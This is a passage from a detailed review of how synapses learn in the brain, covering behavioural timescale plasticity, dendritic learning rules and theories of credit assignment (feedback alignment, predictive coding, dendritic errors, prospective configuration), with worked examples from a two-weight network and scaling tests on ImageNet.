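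The slice results may not carry over to living animals, partly because the researchers filled the cells with a caesium solution to make plateaus possible. The solution blocks potassium channels and makes dendrites more excitable than normal. The treadmill data are less open to that objection, and experiments with nimodipine, a drug that blocks one type of calcium channel, linked the two sets of results. Nimodipine cut the strengthening in slices by 73 percent. When the researchers puffed it around cells in running mice, the plateaus lasted as long as before, but the new voltage rise averaged 1.3 millivolts instead of 6.2.

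Fan, Kim and colleagues (2023) have since produced the effect without a pipette. In *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity*, they used light to activate single CA1 cells at chosen places while mice moved through a virtual environment, and the cells went on to represent those places stably. According to Madar and colleagues, this work filled a gap in the earlier evidence by testing the inputs directly in living animals. Inputs from CA3 had grown stronger, and a general rise in the cell's excitability did not explain this.

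### Moving a place field that already exists

A rule that only strengthens synapses would eventually push all of them to their maximum. Milstein, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations*, therefore tested what a plateau does to a cell that already has a place field. They recorded from 24 CA1 cells in mice on the treadmill. Eight cells already had a field, and the researchers created one in the other 16. They then forced plateaus for a few laps at a second location, up to 150 centimetres from the first, and did the same at a third location in two of the cells.

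In most cases the field moved towards the new location. On average, the voltage increased by up to 6.7 millivolts near the plateau and decreased by up to 3.9 millivolts within the old field. The decrease affected inputs that had been active roughly two to six seconds from the plateau. When the mouse took longer than four or five seconds to get between the two locations, the old field weakened little or not at all.

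Either high activity or the existing strength of the synapses could have caused the weakening, since a cell fires inside its old field and the synapses that drive it there are already strong. The researchers separated the two explanations by changing the cell's voltage. In eight silent cells, they injected current that raised firing from 0.26 to 4.8 spikes a second while they forced plateaus, and the synapses only strengthened. In five place cells, they suppressed firing in the old field from 10.7 to 0.06 spikes a second, and the old field still weakened.

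Whether a synapse strengthens or weakens therefore seems to depend on its current strength and not on the receiving cell's activity. But conditions at the synapse may still matter because, as Milstein and colleagues acknowledge, a pipette at the cell body controls voltage poorly in the dendrites. When they lowered the voltage of silent cells by about 50 millivolts, the synapses strengthened less, as expected if strengthening requires NMDA receptors to open.

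They summarised the rule in an equation:

dW/dt = (Wmax − W) · k⁺ · q⁺(ET · IS) − W · k⁻ · q⁻(ET · IS)

W is the synapse's weight and Wmax its upper limit. ET is the eligibility trace and IS the signal left by the plateau, so their product is large only when both are present. The constants k⁺ and k⁻ set how fast the synapse strengthens and weakens. The functions q⁺ and q⁻ are S-shaped, and q⁻ switches on at a smaller value of ET × IS than q⁺, much as moderate calcium weakens a synapse and high calcium strengthens it.

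Invented numbers can illustrate the equation. Let the maximum weight be 3. For synapses active close to the plateau, suppose each lap adds 40 percent of the remaining distance to the maximum and removes 20 percent of the current weight. A synapse of weight 1 gains 0.8 and loses 0.2, rising to 1.6. One of weight 2.5 gains 0.2 and loses 0.5, falling to 2.2. Over repeated laps, both approach 2, where the gain and loss are equal. A few seconds from the plateau, the overlap is smaller, and the figures might be 5 percent and 20 percent. The balance point there is 0.6, so a strong synapse weakens. Further away there is no overlap, and the weight does not change.

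Repeated plateaus thus move the cell towards a standard place field around the new location, whatever field it had before. Weights cannot grow without limit as they do under Hebb's rule, so the model does not need BCM's sliding threshold. Other models fit much of the same data. *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* (Cone and Shouval, 2021) uses two eligibility traces, one for strengthening synapses and one for weakening them. Madar and colleagues describe another possibility, in which the plateau only strengthens synapses and a fast balancing process weakens others on the same cell.

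### What the eligibility trace is made of

Theorists proposed eligibility traces more than fifty years ago, but physiological evidence for them is recent, and BTSP provides some of the best. No one has yet identified the trace with a particular molecule. Calcium in dendritic spines, the small protrusions that carry most excitatory synapses, returns to normal within tens of milliseconds, which is far too soon for it to be the trace.

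CaMKII, an enzyme that helps strengthen synapses in ordinary LTP, looked like a good candidate for holding the trace. Its subunits can add phosphate to one another, which keeps it active for tens of seconds after the calcium has gone. In *A critical role for CaMKII in behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) found that mice with a mutation at the site where this happens had a severe loss of BTSP, both in living animals and in vitro. BTSP therefore needs CaMKII, but LTP in general does too, so the result does not show whether the enzyme holds the trace or carries out the change afterwards.

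Imaging points to the second role. Madar and colleagues review a 2024 study in which Anant Jain and others used a fluorescent sensor to track CaMKII activity in cultured hippocampal slices. CaMKII became active after a delay, and the activity spread along the stimulated branch of the dendrite instead of staying in the stimulated spine. This signal therefore does not distinguish a synapse that was active from its silent neighbours, as an eligibility trace must. Another proposal is that a calcium store inside the dendrite, the endoplasmic reticulum, takes up calcium during the first event and releases it during the second. Interfering with that release alters BTSP in slices and in living mice, but it is unclear how the store could single out individual synapses.

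### How common BTSP is, and where it occurs

Inducing a plateau shows that BTSP can create a place field, but not how often fields form this way naturally. In *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations*, Grienberger and Magee (2022) looked for signs of BTSP in fields that formed without intervention. On the first day of learning, silent cells acquired place fields in a single lap, on average about 23 laps into the session. The new fields also showed other signs of BTSP.

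Madar and colleagues conclude from such studies that BTSP accounts for a substantial share of new place fields but that fields can form without it. They estimate at most one BTSP-inducing plateau per 200 spikes in a new environment and one per 500 in a familiar one. Direct recordings disagree widely on how often plateaus occur, and some plateaus may be too short to change synapses much. The evidence linking BTSP to behaviour is weaker still. BTSP is more frequent when mice explore somewhere new and when place fields gather around rewards, but researchers lack a good way to block plateaus and test whether the animal then fails to learn.

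There is also less evidence beyond CA1. In CA3, according to the same review, the window is about as long before the plateau as after it when the mouse is in a familiar place, but very lopsided in a new one. In slices of prefrontal cortex, plateau-like events caused slow plasticity with a very different window. Any neuron that produces plateaus might in theory undergo BTSP, but no one knows whether it happens outside pyramidal cells.

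A preprint from November 2025, *Plateau potentials are instructive signals for behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity in the neocortex*, extends the evidence for BTSP to the primary visual cortex of mice. Plateaus were very common in the pyramidal cells of layer 5, one of the cortex's deeper layers. Both natural and forced plateaus quickly and lastingly changed how these cells responded to visual stimuli. In brain slices, pairing input with a plateau a few times changed specific synapses, even when the two were seconds apart. This is the most direct evidence so far for BTSP in the neocortex, the large, layered part of the cortex that handles vision, movement and much else, but it covers only one cell type in one area.

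Dendritic events also seem more varied than the word "plateau" implies. *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons* (2026) describes calcium imaging of 34 CA3 cells in 15 mice during a navigation task, and links more than one kind of dendritic event to changes in the cells' activity. *Tuft Dendrite Spikes Are Accompanied by Selective Input From Distinct Functional Networks* (2026) reports that, in the frontal cortex of mice performing a licking task, spikes in the outermost apical branches came with extended episodes of input to the particular dendrite. That experiment did not test whether the synapses changed.

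### Two learning rules in one neuron

Most BTSP experiments infer changes at synapses from the voltage of the whole cell. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, instead followed individual synapses on pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 of the motor cortex, near its surface. Dolan (2025) describes the method in *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*. Over two weeks, mice learned to press a lever for water when they heard a tone, and became faster and more consistent. Meanwhile, the researchers repeatedly imaged the same neurons with two fluorescent sensors, one for glutamate arriving at a synapse and one for calcium in the receiving cell, which rises when the cell fires. They could therefore compare each synapse's input with the activity around it and see whether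 that synapse then grew stronger.

The pattern of activity that preceded strengthening depended on where the synapse was on the neuron. Synapses on apical dendrites tended to strengthen if they had been active together with nearby synapses, and the ones that strengthened were clustered. Synapses on basal dendrites tended to strengthen if they had been active when the neuron fired, which is close to what Hebb proposed, and the ones that strengthened were not clustered. Most of the strengthening happened in the first days of training, mainly in neurons that later became more involved in the movement.

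These are correlations, and a third factor could produce them. Wright and colleagues therefore also prevented some neurons from firing. Those neurons' basal synapses strengthened less, while their apical synapses went on changing as before. This is the strongest part of the study, because it changes one proposed cause and leaves the other in place. The researchers did not run the equivalent test of the apical rule, which would be to silence a synapse's neighbours and see whether it still strengthened. Calcium sensors are also much slower than spikes, so the study provides little evidence about the millisecond order of spikes that matters in STDP.

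Two other experiments found a similar division between apical and basal branches. In *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022) trained mice to fear a sound. Afterwards, the outer apical dendrites of cells in the auditory cortex responded more strongly to sound, but the basal dendrites did not. The researchers measured the response of whole dendrites, so the change could have come from the synapses, the dendrites' excitability or the input. Madar and colleagues report that a 2025 study, which imaged spines in CA1 during place-field formation, found BTSP mostly on the apical dendrites near the cell body and not on the basal ones. The division therefore appears in three brain areas, though the rule on the apical side may differ between them.

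An artificial network is simpler in this respect, because ordinary backpropagation changes every weight by the same formula. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* draws this contrast and suggests that AI designers might try using several rules within one unit. A standard artificial unit could not use a rule based on neighbouring inputs, because its inputs have no position. Shuffling them along with their weights leaves the sum unchanged.

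It is less clear how deep the difference between the two rules goes. One proposal is that a neuron resembles a small artificial network, with each dendritic branch acting as a unit. If so, synapses that strengthen when their branch is active follow something like Hebb's rule at the scale of the branch, and the two rules might be one rule applied to different outputs. Several local rules could also serve a single goal, such as reducing an error. In UC San Diego's article, Komiyama calls the finding a fundamental change in how we understand the brain's solution to credit assignment. That claim goes further than the experiment, which identified which synapses strengthened but did not independently measure which ones needed to strengthen for the mouse to improve. Wright and Komiyama are more cautious in their own article, where they say they do not know exactly why or how the rules differ.

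Plasticity rules also vary between types of neuron. *The diversity of the plasticitome* (2026), an editorial introducing a collection of studies, describes an experiment in the visual cortex in which the same pairing of spikes strengthened connections between pyramidal cells but weakened those from pyramidal cells to inhibitory basket cells. A model brain that used a single BTSP or STDP curve for every connection would get one of these results wrong.

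All these methods record very little of the brain at once. A pyramidal cell has thousands of synapses, and imaging usually covers a few stretches of its dendrites. Heredi and colleagues measured about ten segments on each of 22 cells from five mice. They found that spines were larger in place cells than in silent cells, which fits the idea that learning had strengthened them. But the 2025 spine-imaging study in CA1 detected no structural change in spines that had just strengthened. The larger spines may take longer to develop, or may have been there before the cell had a place field.

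Nearly all of this evidence comes from mice, usually with their heads fixed in place. Imaging single synapses requires a window in the skull and genes that make neurons produce the sensors, so it can't be done in healthy volunteers.

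## Theories of how a brain could assign credit

Recordings show which synapses change as an animal learns, but not how a synapse several steps away from a movement or a spoken word comes to change in a way that improves that movement or word. Theorists study this problem by designing a network in which every synapse uses only signals that a real synapse could plausibly receive. They then check by mathematics or simulation whether the network as a whole makes smaller errors.

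*Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Ororbia, 2023) sorts several decades of such designs into six groups by where the signals that drive plasticity come from. The five families below are the ones neuroscientists discuss most, and the two-weight network is small enough to try them on. In that network, an input of 1 with w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 0.8 gave an output of 0.4 against a target of 1, so the error e, target minus output, is 0.6. Backpropagation changes w1 in proportion to w2 · e = 0.48. The theories differ mainly in how the first synapse could obtain that number or a good enough substitute.

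### Feedback alignment

Lillicrap and colleagues replaced the copied weight with a fixed random number b. If x is the input, h the hidden unit's activity and η the learning rate, the rules are:

- Δw2 = η · e · h
- Δw1 = η · b · e · x

The rule for w2 is the same as in backpropagation. The rule for w1 contains no information about w2, so the weight transport problem disappears.

Suppose b is 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.5, w1 rises by 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.09, to 0.59, and w2 rises to 0.95 as before. The output goes from 0.4 to about 0.56, compared with 0.70 under backpropagation. The step is smaller but goes in the right direction, because b (0.3) and the original w2 (0.8) have the same sign.

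With b = −0.3, the rule lowers w1 when it ought to raise it, and one might expect the network to fail. If the steps are small, it takes this route instead:

| Moment | w1 | w2 | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| w1 reaches zero | 0 | 1.22 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Output at its lowest | −0.49 | 0.81 | −0.40 | 0.98 |
| w2 reaches zero | −0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Target reached | −1.12 | −0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

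(Dividing one rule by the other shows that w2 + w1²/0.6 stays at about 1.217 throughout, and the rows follow from that.)

When w1 turns negative, so does the hidden unit's activity h, but e stays positive because the output is still too low. The rule for w2 multiplies e by h, so w2 begins to fall. Eventually w2 becomes negative, like b, and from then on the error signal arriving through b pushes w1 in the correct direction. The method is called feedback alignment because the forward weight comes into line with the backward weight, which never changes.

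The same thing happens in larger networks, where the backward weights form a matrix B. Each update to the early weights adds a trace of B to them. Those weights determine the hidden activity, which determines how the later weights change, so the later weights drift towards a form that suits B. Lillicrap and colleagues showed this by training the early weights with the later ones frozen, then the later weights with the early ones frozen, then the early ones again. Learning in the hidden layer became effective only after information about B had passed into the later weights. When no weights were frozen, the angle between the random feedback signal and the backpropagation signal started near 90 degrees and then shrank, though never to zero. A network with many units is also less likely to worsen as much as our network did before improving, because about half of its random backward weights will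 have a useful sign by chance.

Feedback alignment does not explain where e comes from, or how a signal could reach the hidden neurons and change their synapses without changing their activity. It also does poorly in deeper networks and on harder tasks, so several theorists now prefer backward weights that learn. One old method, by John Kolen and Jordan Pollack, gives the forward and backward weights identical increments and lets both decay a little at every step. If the forward weight is 0.8, the backward weight 0.3 and the decay 10 percent, the gap of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.06 in 20 steps, whatever the increments are. Von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, object that this replaces one problem with another, because the two synapses must now somehow receive the same update. Newer schemes estimate the forward weight from the small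 correlations between random noise in one neuron and the activity of another.

### Predictive coding

In predictive coding, neurons compute the errors that an outside program computes in backpropagation. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed the best-known version in 1999 as a model of how the visual cortex learns without a teacher, and Whittington and Bogacz describe how the same circuit can learn from targets.

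The network has value neurons, which carry the activity, and each has an error neuron that compares its activity with what the layer before predicts. For the two-weight network, with y as the output:

- hidden error: ε₁ = h − w1 · x
- output error: ε₂ = y − w2 · h
- settling: h keeps changing in proportion to −ε₁ + w2 · ε₂
- learning, once h has settled: Δw1 = η · ε₁ · x and Δw2 = η · ε₂ · h

When there is no target, the output can change freely and both errors fall to zero, giving h = 0.5 and y = 0.4, as in the ordinary network. When a target holds y at 1, the errors can't both be zero. The hidden activity rises until the effects of the two errors on it balance, at h = 0.793. Then ε₂ is 0.366 and ε₁ is 0.293, which is 0.8 times ε₂. Backpropagation computes the same relation between the errors of neighbouring layers, but here it results from neurons acting on one another. Each weight then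 changes in proportion to the activity of the two neurons it connects, as Hebb proposed, except that one of them is an error neuron.

This removes the objection that a synapse has no access to its error. The network also needs no signal that it is being taught, because the same rules run all the time, and without a target the errors are zero and the synapses don't change.

However, the settling rule still has the weight transport problem, because w2 must also carry the error back down. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that the update for a connection and for its reverse partner is the same product, so weights that start equal stay equal, and a little weight decay brings unequal ones together. The original circuit also pairs each value neuron with exactly one error neuron, and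 nobody has found this pairing in the cortex. Because a prediction must pass through an error neuron at every layer, it crosses more than twice as many synapses as it would without them.

Max and colleagues redesigned the circuit to avoid the last two problems. In their model, value neurons project directly to value neurons in other areas, and error neurons project directly to error neurons in the opposite direction. The two streams meet only within an area, and they need not match exactly. In one test, a network with 1,000 value neurons in its second area did about as well with 500 error neurons as with 1,000. But even small offsets in the error neurons' responses disrupted learning, because an offset can flip an error's sign.

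### Differences in activity over time

A third family has no error neurons at all. The network first settles into a prediction, then the target arrives and activity shifts, and the shift is the error. If x and y are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons, a minus sign marks the prediction and a plus sign marks the outcome, the basic rule is:

Δw = η · (x⁺ · y⁺ − x⁻ · y⁻)

The output weight shows why this can work. Backpropagation's update for w2 is (1 − 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.3, which equals 1 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5. The synapse can therefore make the same total change by weakening according to Hebb's rule in reverse while the network predicts, then strengthening according to the ordinary rule when the target is present. For the hidden unit, the theory requires a connection from the output back to the hidden layer. If that connection also has a strength of 0.8, replacing an output of 0.4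 with the target of 1 raises the hidden unit's input by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the correction reaches the unit as an ordinary change in excitation.

Firing rates never have to be negative, because only the difference between them can be. Feedback can also change the activity of the cells it reaches, as it does in the brain. In equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio published in 2017, the target only nudges the output with a small strength β, and the learning rule divides the difference by β. As β shrinks towards zero, the result approaches the exact gradient for the settled network. However, the input must stay fixed while the network settles twice.

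A synapse that follows such a rule needs a signal for which phase it is in. Whittington and Bogacz discuss two solutions. Brain rhythms might mark the phases, with the prediction in one part of each cycle and the target in the other. Or the output might move gradually from prediction to target, and the synapse could then change according to the sending neuron's activity times the rate of change of the receiving neuron's activity. The classic STDP curve would produce something like this rule. If the receiving neuron is speeding up, more of its spikes fall just after any given input spike than just before it, and the synapse strengthens on balance. But single spike pairs do not yield the classic curve at realistic calcium levels, so the support from STDP is weaker than it seemed in 2019. Even in the gradual version, the synapse has to stop learning when no target is coming.

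O'Reilly has worked out the most detailed biological version, the temporal derivative model. The outcome is whatever the senses deliver next. Prediction and outcome both appear in the pulvinar, part of the thalamus, a structure beneath the cortex that exchanges signals with nearly all of it. Pulvinar neurons receive many ordinary inputs from higher cortical areas, which produce the prediction. They also receive a few very strong inputs from cells in lower areas that fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds and are otherwise silent. Each burst replaces the prediction with the actual outcome. The pulvinar sends the prediction and then the outcome back to the cortex without calculating the difference between them, and the cortex changes as the activity shifts from one to the other.

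A synapse could detect the shift through the competition between CaMKII and DAPK1 that Jang and colleagues suggested, which amounts to subtracting a slow running average of activity from a fast one. For illustration, the fast average might have a time constant of 20 milliseconds and the slow one 100 milliseconds. If activity rises from a steady 1 to 2, then 100 milliseconds later the fast average is 1.99 and the slow one 1.63, a difference of +0.36. If activity drops from a steady 2 to 1, the difference after 100 milliseconds is likewise −0.36, and if activity stays the same, the difference is zero.

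### Feedback to the apical branches

The models just described subtract earlier activity from later activity. Dendritic models instead subtract the signal in one part of a neuron from the signal in another, which they can do at any moment.

Robert Urbanczik and Walter Senn proposed a simple rule of this type in 2014:

Δw = η · [φ(u) − φ(v)] · x

Here v is the voltage in the dendrite (after a correction for leakage), u is the voltage at the cell body, and φ converts a voltage into a firing rate. Only the dendrite's synapses learn. When nothing else drives the cell body, its voltage follows the dendrite's, so the bracket is zero and the weights don't change. When a teaching input pulls the cell body's voltage away, the dendrite's synapses change until the dendrite alone produces the taught activity, and the teaching input can then be removed.

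A hidden neuron has no obvious teaching signal, and João Sacramento, Senn and others suggested in 2018 that its apical branches provide one. These branches receive excitation from the area above and inhibition from local neurons that have learned to imitate that area's activity. In the two-weight network, with no target, the feedback is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and the inhibition is also 0.32, so they cancel. When the target raises the output to 1, the feedback becomes 0.8 while the inhibition stays at about 0.32. The remaining 0.48 is a voltage in the apical dendrite that nudges the cell body, and the basal synapses learn from this change by the same kind of rule. Learning needs no separate phases, and each hidden neuron computes the error it uses.

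Dendritic theories depend on inhibitory neurons accurately copying the activity of other neurons. Von Hünerbein and colleagues, who favour these theories, concede that such a close match is hard to reconcile with how inhibitory neurons combine their inputs. The inhibitory neurons must also learn to copy before the network can learn its task well. In simulations, Max and colleagues found that the error signals degrade when they have to cross more than two areas.

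Another version relies on bursts. An excited apical branch tends to turn a single spike into a burst, as plateau potentials do. A neuron could thus send two messages down one axon, with the rate of events (single spikes or bursts) reporting its activity and the fraction of bursts reporting its error. The rule of Alexandre Payeur and colleagues (2021) is:

Δw = η · (B − P · S) · x

B is the number of bursts, S the number of events, P the usual fraction of bursts, and x a running average of the sending neuron's activity. A neuron that normally bursts in 20 percent of events is expected to produce 10 bursts in 50 events. If it produces 16, its active inputs strengthen, and if it produces 5, they weaken. Some synapses temporarily weaken during a burst and others strengthen, so a receiving cell can respond to one message and not the other. BTSP experiments have established that apical plateaus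 change synapses, but not that the frequency of plateaus encodes a signed error.

Whittington and Bogacz compared the requirements of four of these models for a network with L layers:

| Model | Needs a signal that the target is present | Needs one-to-one wiring | Needs pre-training | Synapses between input and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase difference | Yes | No | No | L − 1 |
| Gradual change in output | Yes | No | No | L − 1 |
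| Predictive coding | No | Yes | No | 2L − 1 |
| Dendritic error | No | Yes | Yes | L − 1 |

Different parts of the brain might use different schemes. Models that encode errors as changes in activity over time suit predicting the next moment of a scene, because the outcome always arrives. When a correction may or may not come, a circuit that represents errors explicitly doesn't need a separate signal to indicate whether it has.

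### Prospective configuration

The theories so far are judged mostly by how closely they approximate backpropagation. To improve the approximation, modellers have kept the target's influence on activity very weak or very brief. Song and colleagues argue that this sacrifices the networks' best feature. If the target acts at full strength and activity settles completely, the neurons reach something like the pattern they should produce after learning, and the weights then change to preserve that pattern. They call this prospective configuration. It needs no new equations, since the main simulations use the predictive coding rules given above.

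Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing because its ear is injured. The model has one input (the sight), one hidden unit and two outputs. The input and every weight are set to 1, so both outputs start at 1. The target is 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell, and the learning rate is 0.2. The units are linear, so one update can be done by hand.

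| | Start | After one step of backpropagation | After one step of prospective configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden activity while learning | – | 1 | 0.67 |
| Weight from sight to hidden unit | 1 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Weight from hidden unit to sound | 1 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Weight from hidden unit to smell | 1 | 1 | 1.04 |
| Expected sound | 1 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Expected smell | 1 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Backpropagation weakens the shared first connection, which also lowers the correct prediction of a salmon smell. Under prospective configuration, the hidden unit's activity first drops to 0.67. This would make the smell output too low, so an error appears there as well, and the weight to that output grows to compensate. Prospective configuration also improves the sound prediction less in one step, so a fair comparison measures how much the smell prediction falls for each unit of improvement in the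 sound prediction. It falls by 0.56 units under backpropagation and 0.17 under prospective configuration.

Song and colleagues found the same pattern in deeper random networks, where backpropagation's changes pointed further from the target as layers were added. On small image-recognition and control tasks, prospective configuration learned faster than backpropagation when it had to update after every example, and it forgot less when two tasks alternated. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method, which makes the comparison fairer. They deliberately chose small networks, because larger ones do well on that image set whichever rule trains them. Each update took around 60 rounds of settling in most tasks, which is slow on an ordinary computer.

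The behavioural evidence is more interesting for neuroscience. In an earlier experiment, people moved a stick to a target while something pushed it in one direction when the background was blue and in the opposite direction when it was red. After a break, some of them felt the "blue" push against a red background. This changed their next movements on blue, even though they had seen no blue. A feedforward network trained by backpropagation can't learn this way, because a weight changes in proportion to the sending unit's activity, and the unit for the blue background is inactive. If activity settles before the weights change, the push reactivates the blue unit and its connections change. Song and colleagues reproduced the behaviour with a six-unit network and with larger, fully connected ones. They also reproduced the results of a brain-imaging study in which people who had just lost on one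 option raised their estimate of the other.

Researchers had already explained both results with Bayesian models, in which the brain works out which situation it is in and then learns about it. A recurrent network that received the push as an input could perhaps do the same with backpropagation. The simulations show that settling before learning explains the data well, but they do not rule out these alternatives.

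The full headline of Oxford University's press release *New research shows that the way the brain learns is different from* (2024) also calls the brain's way of learning "better" than that of AI systems, presenting a theory as if it were an observation about brains. In the release, Rafal Bogacz, who led the work, says there is "a big gap" between the abstract models and what anatomists know about real circuits.

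### Why following a gradient says so little

All these proposals, including the one that presents itself as an alternative to backpropagation, move the weights in a direction that partly agrees with the gradient. There is a simple reason for this. For a small change in the weights, the change in the loss is approximately the gradient dotted with the weight change: multiply each weight's slope by that weight's change and add up the products. In the two-weight network the slopes are −0.48 for w1 and −0.30 for w2, so:

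- Backpropagation changes the weights by 0.24 and 0.15, and the sum is −0.160.
- Feedback alignment with b = 0.3 changes them by 0.09 and 0.15, and the sum is −0.088. The loss actually falls by 0.083.
- Feedback alignment with b = −0.3 changes them by −0.09 and 0.15, and the sum is −0.002, almost nothing.

If performance improves, the sum must be negative, which means the weight change lies less than 90 degrees from the direction of steepest descent. The angle is 27 degrees with b = 0.3 and about 89 degrees with b = −0.3. During the long stretch of the second run when the output was falling, the angle was more than 90 degrees and the network was getting worse. In *Frozen algorithms*, Raman and O'Leary (2021) state the general result that any rule that learns must, on average, move the synapses partly down the gradient, even if it never computes that gradient.

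The argument depends on small steps. With a learning rate of 0.5, the third case in the list raises the loss slightly, from 0.180 to 0.186, because the curvature of the loss outweighs a gain of 0.002. Some biological changes are large, like the tripling of synaptic strength in the BTSP slices, and the gradient at the starting point poorly predicts the effect of changes that large.

"The brain follows gradients" is a weak claim. Half of all possible small changes to a network's weights would improve its performance, so an animal that altered its synapses at random, kept the changes that helped and reversed the others would be following the gradient in this weak sense. It would need no error signal beyond better or worse. "The brain runs backpropagation" is a much stronger claim. It requires that each neuron receive its own signed error, that this error depend on the strengths of the connections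 downstream, and that it reach the synapse in time to be combined with the activity that caused it. Observing that an animal learns fully supports the weak claim but hardly supports the strong one, and refuting the strong claim would not count against the weak one.

Learning rules differ in how closely they agree with the gradient and in how that agreement changes as the network grows. Raman and O'Leary calculate the agreement for random trial and error, measuring it by the cosine of the angle between the rule's changes and the gradient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The cosine averages about 0.8 divided by the square root of the number of synapses, which is 0.008 for 10,000 synapses and 0.0008 for a million. Nearly all of each change is then useless or harmful, because a single number, like a coach's mark out of ten for a tennis serve, is used to adjust every synapse.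 Separate signals for separate groups of neurons reduce the problem. A crude rule whose agreement stays constant as the network grows can even benefit from extra neurons, which make performance more sensitive to helpful changes without making it more sensitive to harmful ones.

Weight updates may not need to match backpropagation's closely either. Max and colleagues found that their networks trained well even when the updates differed from backpropagation's by up to 90 degrees.

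### O'Reilly's claim that only one theory qualifies

In June 2026 O'Reilly argued that the question is already settled in favour of the temporal derivative model, a conclusion he calls "deliberately provocative". He requires a theory of the neocortex to approximate a learning algorithm powerful enough for human-level intelligence, run on known circuits, and have a detailed chemical mechanism at the synapse. He thinks only backpropagation has shown the necessary power, so he rules out Hebb's rule, BCM and STDP. He rejects error neurons because he sees no good evidence that the cortex keeps errors and activity in separate populations, and because standard predictive coding sends only errors up the hierarchy, while neurons in higher areas clearly represent the stimulus itself. He treats BTSP as a fast, specialised process for output neurons that works alongside slower learning.

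The model of Max and colleagues, published two months before O'Reilly's paper, answers one of these objections to error neurons. In it, activity travels between areas by its own route, so higher areas represent stimuli in the ordinary way. O'Reilly's demand for separate populations still applies to the model, and whether it is met depends on recordings from living cortex. It doesn't apply to dendritic theories, since one neuron holds both the activity and the error signal. In August 2026, von Hünerbein and colleagues made an equally strong claim for dendrites, proposing that dendritic compartments are a *necessary* condition for powerful local learning without phases. O'Reilly's model computes its error from changes in activity over time and doesn't need the compartments for that purpose. At least one of these claims of exclusivity must be too strong.

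His own model also meets his first requirement rather easily. Backpropagation's success in engineering comes from exact gradients computed on digital hardware. The temporal derivative model gets credit for that success because O'Reilly showed in 1996 that its differences approximate those gradients, and predictive coding and the dendritic models can be given the same credit by the same kind of proof. Song and colleagues would dispute the requirement itself, since they think the brain may do better by departing from backpropagation.

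O'Reilly's learning rule, unlike those of his rivals, has been tested directly at the chemical level in a synapse. But Jang and colleagues ran the test on synapses in CA1, where BTSP is best established, and O'Reilly himself classes CA1 as an output layer with its own form of learning, so the result has to hold in the neocortex too. Timing is another difficulty, because activity in the cortex rises whenever a stimulus appears and falls whenever it ends. A synapse that responds to every rise and fall would learn from these changes as if they were errors, unless something restricts learning to the right part of the cycle.

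O'Reilly ends *This is how the Neocortex Learns* by calling for more experiments to distinguish the possible circuits and mechanisms, a more modest position than his title. Each theory describes a network designed to learn, so a successful simulation shows only that a network obeying certain biological limits can assign credit. That result matters because for decades many scientists thought it impossible. But error neurons, a shift in activity over time and a voltage in an apical branch can all supply the hidden synapse with 0.8 times the output error, and the weights would then change in much the same way. Only measurements inside a learning brain could show which of these mechanisms it uses, if any.

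## Whether brain-like learning rules work at scale

Most simulations used to support theories of credit assignment involve small networks and easy tasks, on which many rules succeed. People learn much harder tasks, such as reading, driving and telling apart dozens of dog breeds. Evolution cannot have prepared them for these particular tasks, so the brain presumably has a powerful and general way of learning. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, concluded that theorists should judge a proposed rule by its performance on difficult problems as well as by its fit with physiology. On this view, a rule that cannot train a deep network is a weaker candidate for how the cortex learns.

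### The ImageNet trials of 2018

Bartunov and colleagues tested feedback alignment and several versions of target propagation on three standard sets of images: MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of handwritten digits; CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs in ten categories; and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million larger photographs in a thousand categories. In target propagation, a second set of connections learns to run each layer in reverse, so the network can translate the correct answer into a target activity for every hidden layer. Each layer then adjusts its own weights to get closer to its target.

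They also avoided sharing weights across the image. Ordinary convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights at every position, which a brain could do only by keeping huge numbers of synapses identical. In their locally connected networks, each unit still received input from a small patch of the image but had its own weights.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, some of the rules came close to backpropagation. On ImageNet, where random guessing gets 99.9 percent of images wrong, target propagation got 98 to 99 percent of test images wrong and feedback alignment got 93.1 percent wrong. Backpropagation also did poorly on the same network, getting 71.4 percent wrong, partly because the network was small and had no shared weights.

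The researchers found one cause of target propagation's trouble. The correct answer for a labelled photograph is a single category, so passing it backward gives the layer below much the same information for every picture of a terrier, whatever its pose. When they added 512 outputs with more detail about each image, the version that uses no gradients improved greatly on CIFAR-10. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, reports that later versions of target propagation, which train the reverse connections better, have come closer to backpropagation on image tasks.

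The unusual architecture might also have contributed to the poor results. *Biologically-Plausible Learning Algorithms Can Scale to Large Datasets* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tested this by training ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet. The error fell to 33.1 percent with backpropagation but was still 90.5 percent with feedback alignment. Using backpropagation for only the last layer reduced feedback alignment's error to 73.0 percent.

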